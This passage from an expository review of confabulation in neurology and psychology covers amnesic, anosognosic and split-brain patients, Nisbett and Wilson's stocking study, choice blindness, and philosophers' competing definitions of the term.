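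Nahum and colleagues also found some support for faulty control. They used a test in which people first join numbers in order, then alternate between numbers and letters. The more a patient slowed down when alternating, the more false answers he gave on Dalla Barba's questionnaire (r = 0.86). The man with the spy missions was also in this group and took almost seven minutes over the alternating part, so he may again have raised the correlation. In 1996, Schnider and colleagues had found that standard tests of this sort did not distinguish patients who acted on confabulations from other amnesic patients. Neither result is very direct evidence about the theory, because alternating between numbers and letters is not the same as checking a memory.

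The two theories may well describe different failures. Schnider reports on a task from Gilboa's research in which people have to notice that a picture only resembles one they saw earlier. The task produces a brain signal at the same moment as reality filtering does, but with the opposite electrical polarity. He concludes that checking a memory against the past is a separate process from checking it against the present. A patient could fail at either. Someone who correctly remembers treating patients at his clinic, but thinks the memory is of today's work, has failed to check it against the present.

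Dalla Barba uses the term *temporal consciousness* for a person's awareness of their own past, present and future, and he thinks this awareness is disturbed in patients who confabulate. In his view, patients with complete hippocampal damage have lost it, while confabulating patients still have it but apply it to the wrong material, for example by mistaking a habit for what they did yesterday.

Nahum and colleagues complained in 2012 that supporters of such theories had proposed no specific experiments to test them. Dalla Barba's group has since run one, in which participants saw some items once and others four times. Confabulating patients, unlike other amnesic patients, tended to judge that a repeated item had appeared only once. In Schnider's task, confabulating patients make the reverse error of saying that a drawing has appeared before in the present run when it has not. The two errors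 may have a single cause, because someone who cannot work out on which occasions he has seen a picture could make both.

Dalla Barba's account fits the retired office worker's inventory very well. It fits MG's case less well, because MG had no habit of taking friends to a neurology department. Dalla Barba and La Corte suggest that when no habit fits the situation, a patient may come up with the most plausible explanation of where he is. That is reasonable, but it no longer explains confabulation as confusing habits with single events.

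In all three accounts, confabulation results from faulty retrieval or selection. Dalla Barba allows that a patient may have lost the memory of yesterday, but that loss alone would not make him think he had spent the day at his office. Schnider's account has the strongest experimental support for patients who act on their confabulations. No single account explains most false answers to questions, and Nahum and colleagues think such answers probably have several causes.

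### Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's disease makes it harder for people to store new information, so studying patients who have it can help show whether poor storage contributes to confabulation. Dalla Barba (2009), in *Confabulation in Alzheimer’s disease*, describes an experiment in which patients recalled several types of stories, including well-known fairy tales with altered plots. They confabulated most often when recalling the altered tales and when a second task had distracted them as they learned the story. Their confabulations about the altered tales always came from the original version, such as the wolf eating Little Red Riding Hood.

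Distracting the patients made them confabulate more, so poor storage contributed. But a patient who had only forgotten the new plot would have had nothing to say. These patients already knew another version of the story by heart, and they took it for the one they had just heard. The evidence therefore supports a combination of weak storage and faulty selection.

Most people with early Alzheimer's disease have trouble remembering, but Venneri and co-workers found that confabulations were rare at this stage and occurred only when provoked. In the patients who did confabulate, brain scans showed weaker connections between part of the right frontal lobe and the inner temporal lobe. *Clinical Heterogeneity in Alzheimer’s Disease* proposes a separate subtype of the disease, in which patients have an amnesia like that of Korsakoff's syndrome, are markedly disoriented, and both confabulate and misidentify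 people or things. If this subtype is real, the disease shows the same pattern that Schnider found on his ward, where the patients all had amnesia but only some confabulated freely.

The role of faulty control is less clear in Alzheimer's disease than in Nahum's patients. *Relationships Between Confabulations and Mental Time Travel in Alzheimer’s Disease* reviews earlier studies and finds no sign of a link between confabulation and executive functions such as planning and self-control. Confabulation did correlate with general cognitive decline, but that could be true of almost any symptom of dementia. Dalla Barba and his co-workers return to the causes of these confabulations in *Cognitive mechanisms of confabulations in Alzheimer’s Disease* (Gagliardi, La Corte and colleagues, 2026).

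### "Memory damage" as a name for the result

None of this counts against the loosest meaning of "memory damage", which is just that the patient has a false memory. The man who wanted to telephone about his deer hunt and the woman who thought Dr S had shown her a camel both seem to have had one. But a false memory doesn't require brain damage. A healthy person can recall the word "doctor" from a list that did not contain it, so "memory damage" in this sense describes the patients' errors without explaining them.

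These studies also cannot show that people must be amnesic to confabulate. Schnider and colleagues accepted only patients who could recall no more than four words after a delay, and Nahum and colleagues set a similar limit. Both studies would have excluded a woman with an excellent memory who insisted that she could move her paralysed arm.

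## Patients who deny paralysis or blindness, and split-brain patients

The neurologist Norman Geschwind saw a confused patient who, during a visual field test, reported things that were not there. The patient also gave bizarre names to objects held in the hand and could not pick them out of a group afterwards, so the hand had evidently lost feeling. In *Disconnexion syndromes in animals and man*, Geschwind (1965) called these answers "confabulatory responses", although none of them concerned the past.

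He thought he was using the word in its usual sense. In his view, people confabulate when the speech area of the brain lacks some information and they fill the gap with words. The gap may be in memory, as when an amnesic patient tells a doctor that the two of them spent last night in a bar, or in what a patient knows about his own illness, as when he blames badly fitting dentures for speech trouble caused by brain damage.

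### Reasons for not moving an arm

In 1914 the neurologist Joseph Babinski introduced the word *anosognosia* for unawareness of paralysis on one side of the body. Doctors now also use it for unawareness of other deficits. Bartolomeo, de Vito and Seidel Malkinson (2017) report in *Space-related confabulations after right hemisphere damage* that unawareness of paralysis affects 54% of patients whose paralysis follows damage to the right hemisphere, but only 9% of those with damage to the left. It usually fades. In another study they cite, 32% of patients had it three days after a stroke, 18% after a week and 5% after six months.

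When a doctor asks such a patient to raise both arms, only the healthy one goes up, but the patient may say that both did. Todd Feinberg and his co-workers call this an *illusory limb movement*. In *Illusory limb movements in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, they tested 11 people with a weak left arm after a stroke. Five clearly confabulated in this way, and patients with more severe anosognosia were more likely to do so.

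Other patients concede that the arm did not move and give a reason. Hirstein quotes "My arthritis is bothering me" and "I'm tired of following your commands". Either statement may be true, but the patient is mistaken in thinking it explains why the arm did not move.

Paralyzed patients who claim to have moved may have some basis for the claim. *Understanding motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, a review of experiments, suggests that the brain has a mechanism that detects when a movement does not match the one it predicted. If that mechanism fails, a patient who tries to raise his arm may feel it rise. His claim would then be an honest report of an illusion, and in that respect better grounded than a baseless story about yesterday. But he could also look at the arm, and a healthy person whose arm felt raised while it lay on the blanket would notice the conflict.

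Bartolomeo and his co-authors describe a woman who said she could move her left limbs, but burst into tears when the examiner asked her to. They suggest that her right hemisphere had registered the paralysis, while her left hemisphere, which controlled her speech, had not. She might equally have cried because she had just discovered that she could not move them.

### Sixty-two people with half the brain asleep

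Some doctors have explained anosognosia by the patient's motives, as others have explained the stories that amnesic patients tell. In 1955 Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn proposed that patients deny an illness because they don't want to have it, and that their personality before the illness determines whether they deny it.

Results from the Wada test make this hard to believe as a general explanation. Meador, Loring and colleagues (2000), in *Anosognosia and asomatognosia during intracarotid amobarbital inactivation*, studied 62 people having the test before epilepsy surgery. While a drug inactivated the hemisphere not dominant for language, 88% were unaware that the opposite side of their body was paralysed. At some point, 82% could not recognise their own hand and thought it was somebody else's. Only 3% had neither problem.

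These people presumably knew they had epilepsy when they came to the hospital, and it would be a strange coincidence if nearly all of them had a personality prone to denying illness. Motive also doesn't explain why anosognosia mostly follows damage to the right side of the brain, or why it tends to disappear in the weeks after a stroke.

Still, 88% were unaware, which is not the same as confabulating. A person who has not noticed that her arm has dropped is uninformed, and she may say nothing about it. But when the researchers asked the last 32 patients further questions, 23 thought that both their arms were in the air, which is a definite and false claim about where an arm is.

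Answers to the same questions showed that patients could know one fact about the arm and not another. Of the 24 who did not recognise their own hand, five knew that their arm was weak and nine had correctly located it on the table. Meador and colleagues concluded that several mechanisms are probably involved. If so, even "unaware of paralysis" is too broad a description of these patients' deficits.

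### Blind patients who describe the room

People with *Anton's syndrome* are at least partly blind but insist that they can see. They usually have damage to both occipital lobes, at the back of the brain. Geschwind writes that patients who deny their blindness may describe many of the objects in the room in detail. When they fail at a task, they may say that the light is poor or that they are not wearing their glasses.

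Geschwind noticed that people who lose their sight through damage to the eyes seldom deny it, unless they are also demented or confused. One man who denied his blindness had infections in both eyes, but he was also feverish and drowsy. Patients blinded by strokes in the occipital lobes often deny it even when they have no marked dementia.

To explain this, Geschwind proposed a mechanism that he called highly speculative. When the eyes fail, the regions that normally pass visual information to the speech area still work and signal darkness, so the patient reports that everything has gone black. When those regions are destroyed, the speech area receives no signal, not even one for darkness, and begins to respond to random activity. On this account, a blind patient who describes the furniture has also lost the means of detecting his blindness.

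Feinberg (1994), in *Anosognosia and visuoverbal confabulation*, tested whether patients who deny paralysis also describe things they have not seen. He and his co-workers showed objects on the left side to nine patients with right-hemisphere strokes, all of whom had weakness and vision loss on that side. They recorded whether each patient named the object correctly, named it wrongly, or admitted not perceiving it. When the objects appeared only briefly, patients who denied their paralysis made more errors than the others and were less likely to admit not perceiving the object. With longer presentations, the patients who knew they were paralysed named more objects correctly, but the deniers continued to make more errors.

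The two groups did not differ in the size or location of their strokes, in disorientation, or in how much they neglected the left side of space. But with only nine people, the study could easily have missed a sizeable difference. Lu and colleagues had patients point to sandpaper, metal or cloth, and found no link between confabulating and denying paralysis. They tested touch during a few minutes of anaesthesia, whereas Feinberg tested vision after a stroke, so both results could be right.

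### The snow scene and the chicken shed

The corpus callosum is the large bundle of fibres that connects the two hemispheres. Surgeons have cut it in some people with severe epilepsy to control their seizures. In these split-brain patients, a picture flashed to one side of where they are looking reaches the hemisphere on the opposite side. The left hemisphere usually controls speech and the right hand, and the right hemisphere controls the left hand.

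Michael Gazzaniga describes his best-known experiment, done with Joseph LeDoux, in Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998). The patient's right hemisphere received a picture of a snowstorm and his left a picture of a bird's foot. He then chose matching pictures from a set in front of him, pointing with his left hand to a shovel, which goes with snow, and with his right to a chicken, which goes with the foot.

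The experimenters asked the split-brain patient why his left hand was pointing to the shovel. The reason was the picture of a snowstorm, but that picture had never reached the hemisphere that controlled his speech. He immediately replied that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed, though he could have said that he didn't know.

Gazzaniga attributes such answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere, a mechanism that constantly looks for explanations of what the person does. *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study consciousness the way we do today* gives another example. When the written command "stand up" went to a patient's right hemisphere, he stood and said he had needed to stretch.

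The man with the shovel had not forgotten the snowstorm, because the hemisphere he spoke from never had that information. A defender of the memory criterion might still say that he made a memory error of a sort, since he was wrongly reporting why he had made a choice a few seconds earlier. That argument is harder to make about Geschwind's own patient with a similar disconnection, who was describing an object he was touching as he spoke. He said that a half-dollar in his left hand was a cigarette lighter.

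Researchers have since revised parts of the classic account. In *Split-Brain*, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) report that split-brain patients can locate a stimulus anywhere in the visual field, and can answer with either hand or in words. When earlier patients said that they saw "nothing" on the left, they may have meant that they could not identify what was there. In some experiments, which hand the patient answers with also makes little difference, so the division of labour between the man's two hands does not hold for every patient and task.

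Yair Pinto and his co-workers concluded in *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited* (2017) that a split-brain patient is one conscious agent with two unconnected streams of perception. Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) reply that the hemispheres may seem unified only because each picks up cues from the other, such as small movements of the eyes or face. De Haan and his co-authors, who include people from both sides, say the evidence cannot yet settle the disagreement.

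The disagreement affects what kind of confabulation the chicken-shed explanation is. If the patient has two minds, the one that speaks was explaining the other's choice, but if he has one, he misreported his own reason for choosing the shovel. Either way the explanation had no basis, and even *The Split-Brain Phenomenon Revisited* lists confabulation after left-hand actions among five hallmarks of the condition. The newer findings also make his confidence more surprising, because if he could tell that something had appeared on the left, he had grounds to suspect that his explanation omitted it.

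Patients with an intact corpus callosum can do something similar. Bartolomeo and his co-authors retell the case of P.S., who after a stroke ignored the left side of what she saw. Examiners showed her drawings of two houses that were identical except that one was on fire on its left side. She saw no difference and thought it silly to have to choose between them, but whenever the examiners made her choose one to live in, she chose the one that was not burning. Another patient also preferred the house without the fire, and said it had an extra fireplace. A third repeatedly chose the burning house, saying it was roomier.

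Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that in such cases the left hemisphere receives poor information from the damaged right one, and the patient's explanation is an attempt to make sense of it. They predict that patients who confabulate have worse communication between the hemispheres than those who do not. However, P.S. did not invent a fireplace, although she could not see the fire either.

### Two faults

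Hirstein proposed his *two-phase theory* to explain why some people who lack information confabulate while others admit that they do not know. He thinks confabulation requires two failures. First, a perceptual or memory system fails, and the patient produces a bad answer. Then the executive processes that normally test such answers fail to reject it.

Someone with only the first fault would notice the problem and seek help. A man who wakes up blind with his executive processes intact may briefly imagine that he sees a chair, but he will soon realise he is imagining it. If his executive processes are also damaged, he will tell the nurse that he sees a chair. Amnesic patients who freely admit that they cannot remember, like many of those with damage limited to the hippocampus, have only the first fault.

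This could also explain why a patient can be sensible about everything except his arm. Hirstein suggests that people may have several separate processes for checking their thoughts, rather than a single general ability. Each process would check some of what they perceive or remember, so damage may disable one and spare the rest.

Split-brain patients are the hardest cases for the theory. Their surgeons cut a connection but left the frontal lobes in place, and Gazzaniga finds that the operation does not seem to impair the left hemisphere's ability to solve problems, so it is unclear what the second fault is. Hirstein could say that the cut causes both faults, because it keeps information about the snowstorm from both the process that produces the explanation and whatever checks it. That would explain why the man could not correct his story, but not why he failed to notice that he had no idea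 why his left hand had moved.

In *Confabulation and delusion*, a review of Hirstein's book *Brain Fiction*, Langdon (2009) doubts that a failure of any single checking mechanism can unify so many different symptoms. Sarah Robins also argues against a single account this broad. If there were only one checking mechanism, patients who confabulate about an arm should also tend to confabulate about what they see. Feinberg's results fit that prediction, but Lu's do not. If there are many mechanisms, as Hirstein suggests, his theory is compatible with both results, but it then predicts little and gives the patients no common cause beyond the failure of some check in each of them.

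Schnider's reality filter shows how specific a check may be. A patient whose filter has failed may set off for a job he left years ago, but the same failure doesn't obviously explain why a patient would think a paralysed arm was raised.

Gazzaniga, however, reports that when split-brain patients take memory tests, the left hemisphere generates many false reports and the right hemisphere does not. The process that produced the chicken shed explanation may therefore produce false memories too. But these are everyday false memories that healthy people also have, and Schnider distinguishes them from his patients' confabulations.

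### Answering an unanswerable question

Max Coltheart and Martha Turner define confabulation much more simply than Hirstein does, as answering a question one cannot answer. Their definition doesn't involve brain damage or checking. It fits the man with the shovel almost perfectly, because the experimenters asked him for a reason he had no way of giving. It also covers the office worker's inventory and the lucky "Tuesday", since it requires neither a false answer nor a memory.

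The formula works only if "unanswerable" means that *this person* lacks the information. Nobody can say who Princess Lolita is, and most of Schnider's confabulating patients did not try. The question "What did you do yesterday?" has an answer, but an amnesic patient cannot supply it. Even with that meaning, "Did you raise your left arm?" is a doubtful case, because the patient could look.

The formula also wrongly counts guesses as confabulation. A student who doesn't know the date of a battle and writes down 1415, hoping for a mark, has answered a question she could not answer. Hirstein's definition excludes her because she does not believe what she wrote and is not confident of it. The formula also seems to require that somebody ask a question. But the dentist who left the hospital to treat his patients was not answering anyone, though one could say that he was answering a question he had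 put to himself.

### Denials, delusions and guesses

People who keep the word "confabulation" for false memories can reply that medicine already has other names for these cases: denial for the paralysed patient, delusion for the man who disowns his arm, and guessing for the split-brain patient. Bartolomeo and his co-authors are fairly cautious about the wider use. They start from a definition of confabulation as a distortion of memory, and defend the wider use only as a "broad sense" of the word, on the ground that their patients' claims resemble classic confabulations.

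But "anosognosia" names only the patient's condition, which is that he does not know about his paralysis, and he may still confabulate when he talks about it. Korsakoff's syndrome has a name too, and nobody doubts that people with it can confabulate. If a paralyzed patient says only that he feels fine, the word "denial" is enough. But "denial" does not describe his claim that he has just raised his arm, or his remark about arthritis, in which he accepts that the arm did not move.

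"Guess" does not fit Geschwind's patient with the half-dollar very well either. When asked whether the object had corners, he replied, "Oh, yes, there's one, there's another." The question was leading, and he may have been eager to please. But if he had known that "cigarette lighter" was only a guess, he would have had little reason to say that he had found corners on the coin.

The case for "delusion" is better. Bartolomeo and his co-authors quote a patient who thought the left arm in the bed belonged to the patient's brother. According to the patient, gangsters had chopped off the brother's arms and thrown them into a river, and the patient had found this one on waking in a coffin. The patient told this to everyone, and nobody believed it. The belief resists correction and fits badly with everything else a person knows, and Bernecker gives these as the marks of a delusion.

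Yet the patient also said of the coffin, "that's what I remember". Under a memory criterion, the claim about waking in the coffin can therefore be a confabulation, because it is a false report about a memory, but the claim that this is the brother's arm cannot. The patient made both claims after the same brain damage and offered one to explain the other, so it would be more natural to call the whole story a delusion, or to allow that both parts are confabulations.

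The patients in this section behave enough like Korsakoff's patients for the word "confabulation" to cover both. They make sincere and confident claims without the information they would need, and they miss signs of error that a healthy person would be expected to catch. The evidence that one kind of brain failure causes all these cases is much weaker. A doctor can describe both the inventory and the chicken shed as confabulations, but should not expect a treatment for one patient to help the other.

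Even used this broadly, the word need not cover every false statement about the body. *Illusory hand movements in the absence of asomatognosia spatial neglect and anosognosia for hemiplegia* defines confabulation as an erroneous statement made with apparent conviction and no intention to deceive, which would include the traveller with the wrong platform number. Hirstein's conditions are stricter. After a brain haemorrhage, one man felt a third arm. He told an examiner that he had three hands and counted them aloud, but he also said of this belief, "I know it's a nonsense". Because he knew something was wrong with the thought, he was not confabulating on Hirstein's definition.

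## Healthy people who explain their own choices

The social psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by, who thought they were taking part in a consumer survey, which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row was the best quality. They reported in *Telling more than we can know* (1977) that people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, give the shares from left to right as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%, which works out at 6, 9, 16 and 21 people.

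When the interviewers asked for reasons, people cited features such as the knit, elasticity or sheerness of the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. When the interviewers asked directly whether it might have mattered, nearly everyone said no, usually with a worried glance, as though they had misheard or were talking to a madman.

These people were ordinary shoppers, not patients with brain damage or amnesia. They knew which pair they had just picked, but they were apparently wrong about why they had picked it. If they were confabulating, confabulation doesn't require brain damage or a faulty memory.

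### What the stockings show

Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident while trying to influence people with the smell of the garments. If the passers-by had chosen at random, a spread this uneven would occur in about one in 70 surveys, so the preference is probably real. But later results are mixed. Nakajima and colleagues cite several studies in which people preferred the middle of a row, and one in which they preferred the right only when in a hurry. In their own study of a Japanese cafeteria, customers took about twice as many chopsticks from the right-hand bin as from the left.

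The cause of the preference is also uncertain. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that shoppers look from left to right and hold off choosing until late. Nakajima suspects that which hand people use matters more. In an earlier experiment, he and two co-workers put a blood-pressure cuff on one of people's arms to get them to use a particular hand. Those who used the right hand took 62% of their items from the rightmost row, and those who used the left took 63% from the leftmost. This result may not apply to the stockings, since the passers-by only had to say which pair was best. But if psychologists disagree about why people chose the right-hand pair, it is unreasonable to expect the shoppers to have known.

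The survey also doesn't show which people were wrong to deny that position influenced them. If position had no effect, about 13 of the 52 would have chosen the rightmost pair. In fact 21 did, so position accounts for about eight of those choices, but we can't tell which ones. The other people may have been right to deny its influence. But anyone who said that one pair was sheerer than the rest was wrong.

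Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, raise an objection that they credit to Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller. Suppose a shopper looks at the stockings from left to right and prefers each new pair to the one before unless it is worse. She will end up with the rightmost pair, but she is right to say that she chose on quality, because position only settled the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

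This is a good objection, but it only partly vindicates the shoppers. Anyone who followed the rule strictly and saw no difference between the pairs would have picked the rightmost one, and 31 of the 52 picked a different pair. A shopper who did follow the rule found only that the last pair was no worse than the others, so if she says it was sheerer, she is adding something she did not observe.

In *Stranger than Fiction*, the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti imagines three participants in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking survey who all say they chose the rightmost pair because it was the brightest. Sylvia believed this when she chose, and it was her reason for choosing. Her belief about the stockings is false, but her explanation of her choice is correct, so she is not confabulating. Roberto chose the pair because of its position and came up with the brightness afterwards, so he is confabulating.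 Swati also chose by position, but she thinks the interviewer wants to know what is good about the pair, so she is not trying to say what caused her choice. The survey answers don't distinguish these three cases. Bortolotti assumes, as Nisbett and Wilson did, that most participants were like Roberto, which is plausible but goes beyond the data.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. Sylvia, for example, can correctly report the process (she compared the pairs and took the one that looked brightest) without knowing why that pair looked brightest to her.

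Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments avoids the problem about the order of looking. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name, for example, a detergent. On average, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could still recall nearly all of the pairs. About half of those who gave an expected answer would have given it anyway, so some of their explanations may have been correct.

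Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour with the same general theories an onlooker would use. This seems too strong, because Newell and Shanks cite later studies in which people predicted their own responses better than observers did, so those people must have had some information the observers lacked. Newell and Shanks found little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions in the research they reviewed, though Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that the two understate that evidence.

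### Defending the wrong face

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to catch people giving reasons that could not be right. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the face they found more attractive in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call the failure to notice the swap *choice blindness* and present it as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work.

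Participants noticed 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time. Including switches they claimed in a later interview to have noticed raised the total to at most 26%. They did no better when the two faces were less alike, but they noticed more switches when they had unlimited time to look.

Raters who did not know which photographs had been switched found that people defended the rejected faces with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the chosen ones. Some people cited a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave a reason that fitted only the chosen face, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Many comments were too general to link to either face. Reasons that cite a feature only the rejected face had are the clearest evidence of confabulation, so not every unnoticed switch is equally good evidence.

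Johansson and colleagues mention a more radical possibility, that confabulation is the norm and the truthfulness of a report has to be argued for. True and false stories can sound the same, so the similarity between the two sets of reasons does not establish this. The radiologist believed MG's made-up story about his friend, but that doesn't mean the other patients in the waiting room had made up theirs.

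*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) says that researchers have replicated choice blindness in a variety of domains. The Swedish group that invented the method has also used it on shoppers tasting jam and smelling tea. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

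Some participants may notice a switch but be too polite or embarrassed to mention it. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that the interviews afterwards ruled this out. However, *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) uses changes in pupil size, along with behaviour, as evidence that many participants detect the switch without reporting it. A participant who knowingly praises the wrong photograph is not confabulating, because she does not believe what she says. She is like the people who invented thefts on an experimenter's orders, except that the experimenter did not ask her to pretend. If many participants do this, the published figures overstate how often healthy people confabulate in these experiments.

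### Is choice blindness a memory failure?

A participant who says "I chose her because of her dark hair" is claiming both that she chose this woman and that the hair was the reason. The first is a false claim about what she did a few seconds ago. Someone who reserves "confabulation" for false memories could therefore count this case without changing the definition, if the participant seems to remember choosing this face and is not just taking the experimenter's word for it.

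*Restoring sight in choice blindness* suggests that people accept the wrong photograph when they have only a weak or noisy representation of the one they chose. That would make choice blindness partly an ordinary memory failure, since someone who glances at two strangers for a few seconds has no particular reason to remember their faces.

Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, tested whether forgetting explains choice blindness. They asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic 20 faces looked on a ten-point scale and then to justify some of the ratings. They changed three of the ratings by three points before showing them to participants, who missed about 41% of these changes. Later the researchers explained that some ratings had been false and asked people to recall the originals. People gave the false rating in only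 3% of trials, and they remembered the original ratings no better when they had noticed the change than when they had missed it.

This suggests that participants had retained the right answer but failed to use it, much as HW failed to use his knowledge of his four children. The evidence is not conclusive, because someone who has forgotten a rating can look at the face again and come up with a similar number, which would look like a memory of the first one. Changing a number by three points is also less dramatic than swapping one woman for another.

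*Self-delivered misinformation* (Stille, Norin and Sikström, 2017) describes a version of the experiment that tested memory. Participants watched a short film and answered questions about it, and the researchers then altered some of the answers with stickers. Most participants failed to notice and justified answers they had never given.

Choice blindness is therefore weak evidence against requiring a memory. The stockings and the detergent are better evidence, because the shoppers knew which pair they had chosen and the students could recall the word pairs. People also make the same mistake when they have nothing to remember, which answers the objection that any explanation of a past choice is a claim about the past, and so about memory. Nisbett and Wilson cite experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present,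 and that participants denied that the others had influenced them. When Latané and Darley described the experiments to other people and asked how they would behave, those people also said that the presence of others would make no difference.

### An arm that belongs to someone else

Healthy people can also give explanations that sound like those of paralysed patients. Bernecker describes a study in which Rahmanovic and colleagues hypnotised participants, suggested that their non-dominant hand and arm belonged to someone else, and told them to forget the suggestion. The researchers then asked participants to pick up objects from a tray beside that arm. When participants used the other arm, the researchers asked why, and heard answers such as "my other arm is paralyzed". When the researchers asked what participants would say if a doctor examined the arm and found that it was normal and their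 own, some said the doctor would be wrong.

This is good evidence that such statements don't require a stroke. It is less useful for deciding whether they require a memory problem, because the instruction to forget was meant to create one. A participant who remembered the suggestion would have known why the arm felt strange. People under hypnosis may also be playing along, so their statements may not be sincere.

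### Could they have known?

Bernecker uses the stockings and hypnosis studies to argue against Hirstein's definition of confabulation, whose fifth condition is that the speaker *should* know that the thought is ill-grounded. Bernecker argues that people can only be obliged to know what they are able to find out. The shoppers could not find out by introspection why they had preferred the right-hand pair, and the hypnotised participants could not find out why their arm felt different. On Hirstein's definition, then, none of them is confabulating.

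The problem gets worse if Hirstein replies that he means only what a speaker with a properly working brain would know, not what the speaker is obliged to know. The shoppers presumably had properly working brains, and they still did not know. So Hirstein cannot keep the condition in this form and also hold, as he does, that healthy people confabulate.

A better reply is that the shoppers could have discovered that they had no good grounds, even if they could not have found the real cause. Anyone who compared all four pairs carefully would have seen that none was sheerer than the rest. Similarly, people in the photograph experiment could have noticed the switch, as some did.

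This reply works for the stockings, but not for another of Bortolotti's examples. Freya chooses between nightgowns that differ. She picks one because it is on the right, but says she chose it because it is softer. It is softer, so feeling the nightgowns again would only make her more confident. Her explanation is still ill-grounded, and nothing she could do in the shop would reveal this. If Freya is confabulating, Bernecker is right that the fifth condition is too strict.

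Bernecker also considers a weaker condition, that the speaker should know "under normal conditions" that the thought is ill-grounded. But even in normal conditions people often cannot tell that a thought is ill-grounded, for instance when it comes from a stereotype. Hirstein presumably would not want to call every stereotype a confabulation. If he avoids this by defining "normal conditions" as those in which nobody is confabulating, his definition of confabulation becomes circular.

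### Bortolotti's account

On Bortolotti's own account, everyday confabulation has two necessary features. The person is ignorant of some of the key causes of an attitude or choice, and she makes an ill-grounded claim about what caused it. The account does not require that she should know better. Often she also commits herself to further beliefs that do not fit the facts, such as Roberto's belief that his stockings are brighter, but this is not necessary, and Freya does not do it.

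Bortolotti argues that people do not say "I don't know" because they are unaware that they don't know. The information they need may be unavailable to them. A shopper may never have heard of position effects, or may find it absurd that they would apply to stockings. A company director may have learned about unconscious bias in a training course but refuse to believe that she is biased. In Bortolotti's example, this director hires Tim instead of Arya and says that Tim was more confident and more experienced, when the two were equal on both counts.

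Some philosophers take such cases to show that people do not know their own minds. Bortolotti replies that the shopper knows which pair she prefers and the director knows whom she chose, and that they are ignorant only of how they came to choose. This reply is reasonable for the stockings case, but it does not extend to choice blindness. If a participant sincerely says that she preferred the dark-haired woman, she is wrong about what she chose as well as why.

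Bortolotti also claims, more unusually, that confabulating can be good for people and even for their knowledge. Someone who gives reasons for her choices sees herself as competent and fairly consistent, and Bortolotti cites research suggesting that people who see themselves this way persist longer and achieve more of their goals. In one study, graduates looking for work who played down how much their preferences had changed felt better about their prospects and were more likely to get desirable offers. Giving a reason for a choice also opens it to discussion. If the director says that Tim had more experience, a colleague can compare the two CVs, but there is less to check if the director says only "I just preferred him."

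Bortolotti does not think these benefits cancel the drawbacks. She accepts that an accurate explanation would represent the world better, and argues only that it might do less for a person's confidence. The evidence for this is indirect, because it mostly concerns people with a high opinion of themselves rather than people who have just confabulated. The benefits and drawbacks may also affect different people, as when the director keeps thinking of herself as fair but Arya does not get the job.

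If confabulating has these benefits, it may be normal in a healthy mind rather than a sign that something has gone wrong. That would make Freya's case different from HW's, even if the two are similarly confident.

### Robins's case for separating the two

Sarah Robins argues that mnemonic confabulation, where someone seems to remember something, does not belong with these other cases. She thinks it differs in three ways from what the broad accounts describe.

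The broad accounts explain a lucky true answer, such as the man with Korsakoff's syndrome naming the right day, by saying that it came from a system that usually gets things wrong. Robins is concerned with how a single apparent memory came about, a process that can go wrong once in a person whose memory is otherwise fine. She also says that the broad cases are mostly explanations, which people give without proper grounds when asked why they did something. A person who seems to remember a party is not explaining anything, and seeming to remember it gives him at least some grounds for believing that it happened.

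Robins's other argument is about recovery. A shopper who reads about position effects can give a better explanation next time, without confabulating. But a man who has lost all memory of his graduation party can learn what happened from a video and still not remember it. Robins concludes that mnemonic confabulation is more like hallucination than like the shoppers' explanations, with which it shares only a name.

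Her point about single memories is a fair criticism of any account that requires a faulty system. The other two arguments are less convincing. Many cases outside memory are not explanations either. The patient who said a half-dollar was a cigarette lighter was naming an object, and the paralysed patients who said they had raised both arms were describing a movement. A person can also have some grounds for a claim without having adequate ones. HW may have seemed to remember a wedding four months earlier, but he also knew he had four grown children.

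The argument about recovery compares different kinds of success. After reading about position effects, the shopper has a true belief about why she chose the stockings, but she still cannot introspect the cause. Similarly, the man who has watched the video has a true belief about his party but still cannot remember it. If a true belief learned from an outside source is enough for the shopper to recover, it should be enough for him too, unless one has already decided that memory is a special case.

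### Bias, mistakes and horoscopes

Robins is right that the broad sense does not name a single phenomenon, even if not all of her reasons hold. The patients' errors already seemed to have more than one cause, and as far as anyone can tell, nothing had failed in the shopper. The broad sense is better understood as naming a family of similar errors, in which someone sincerely claims something on inadequate grounds without realising that the grounds are inadequate.

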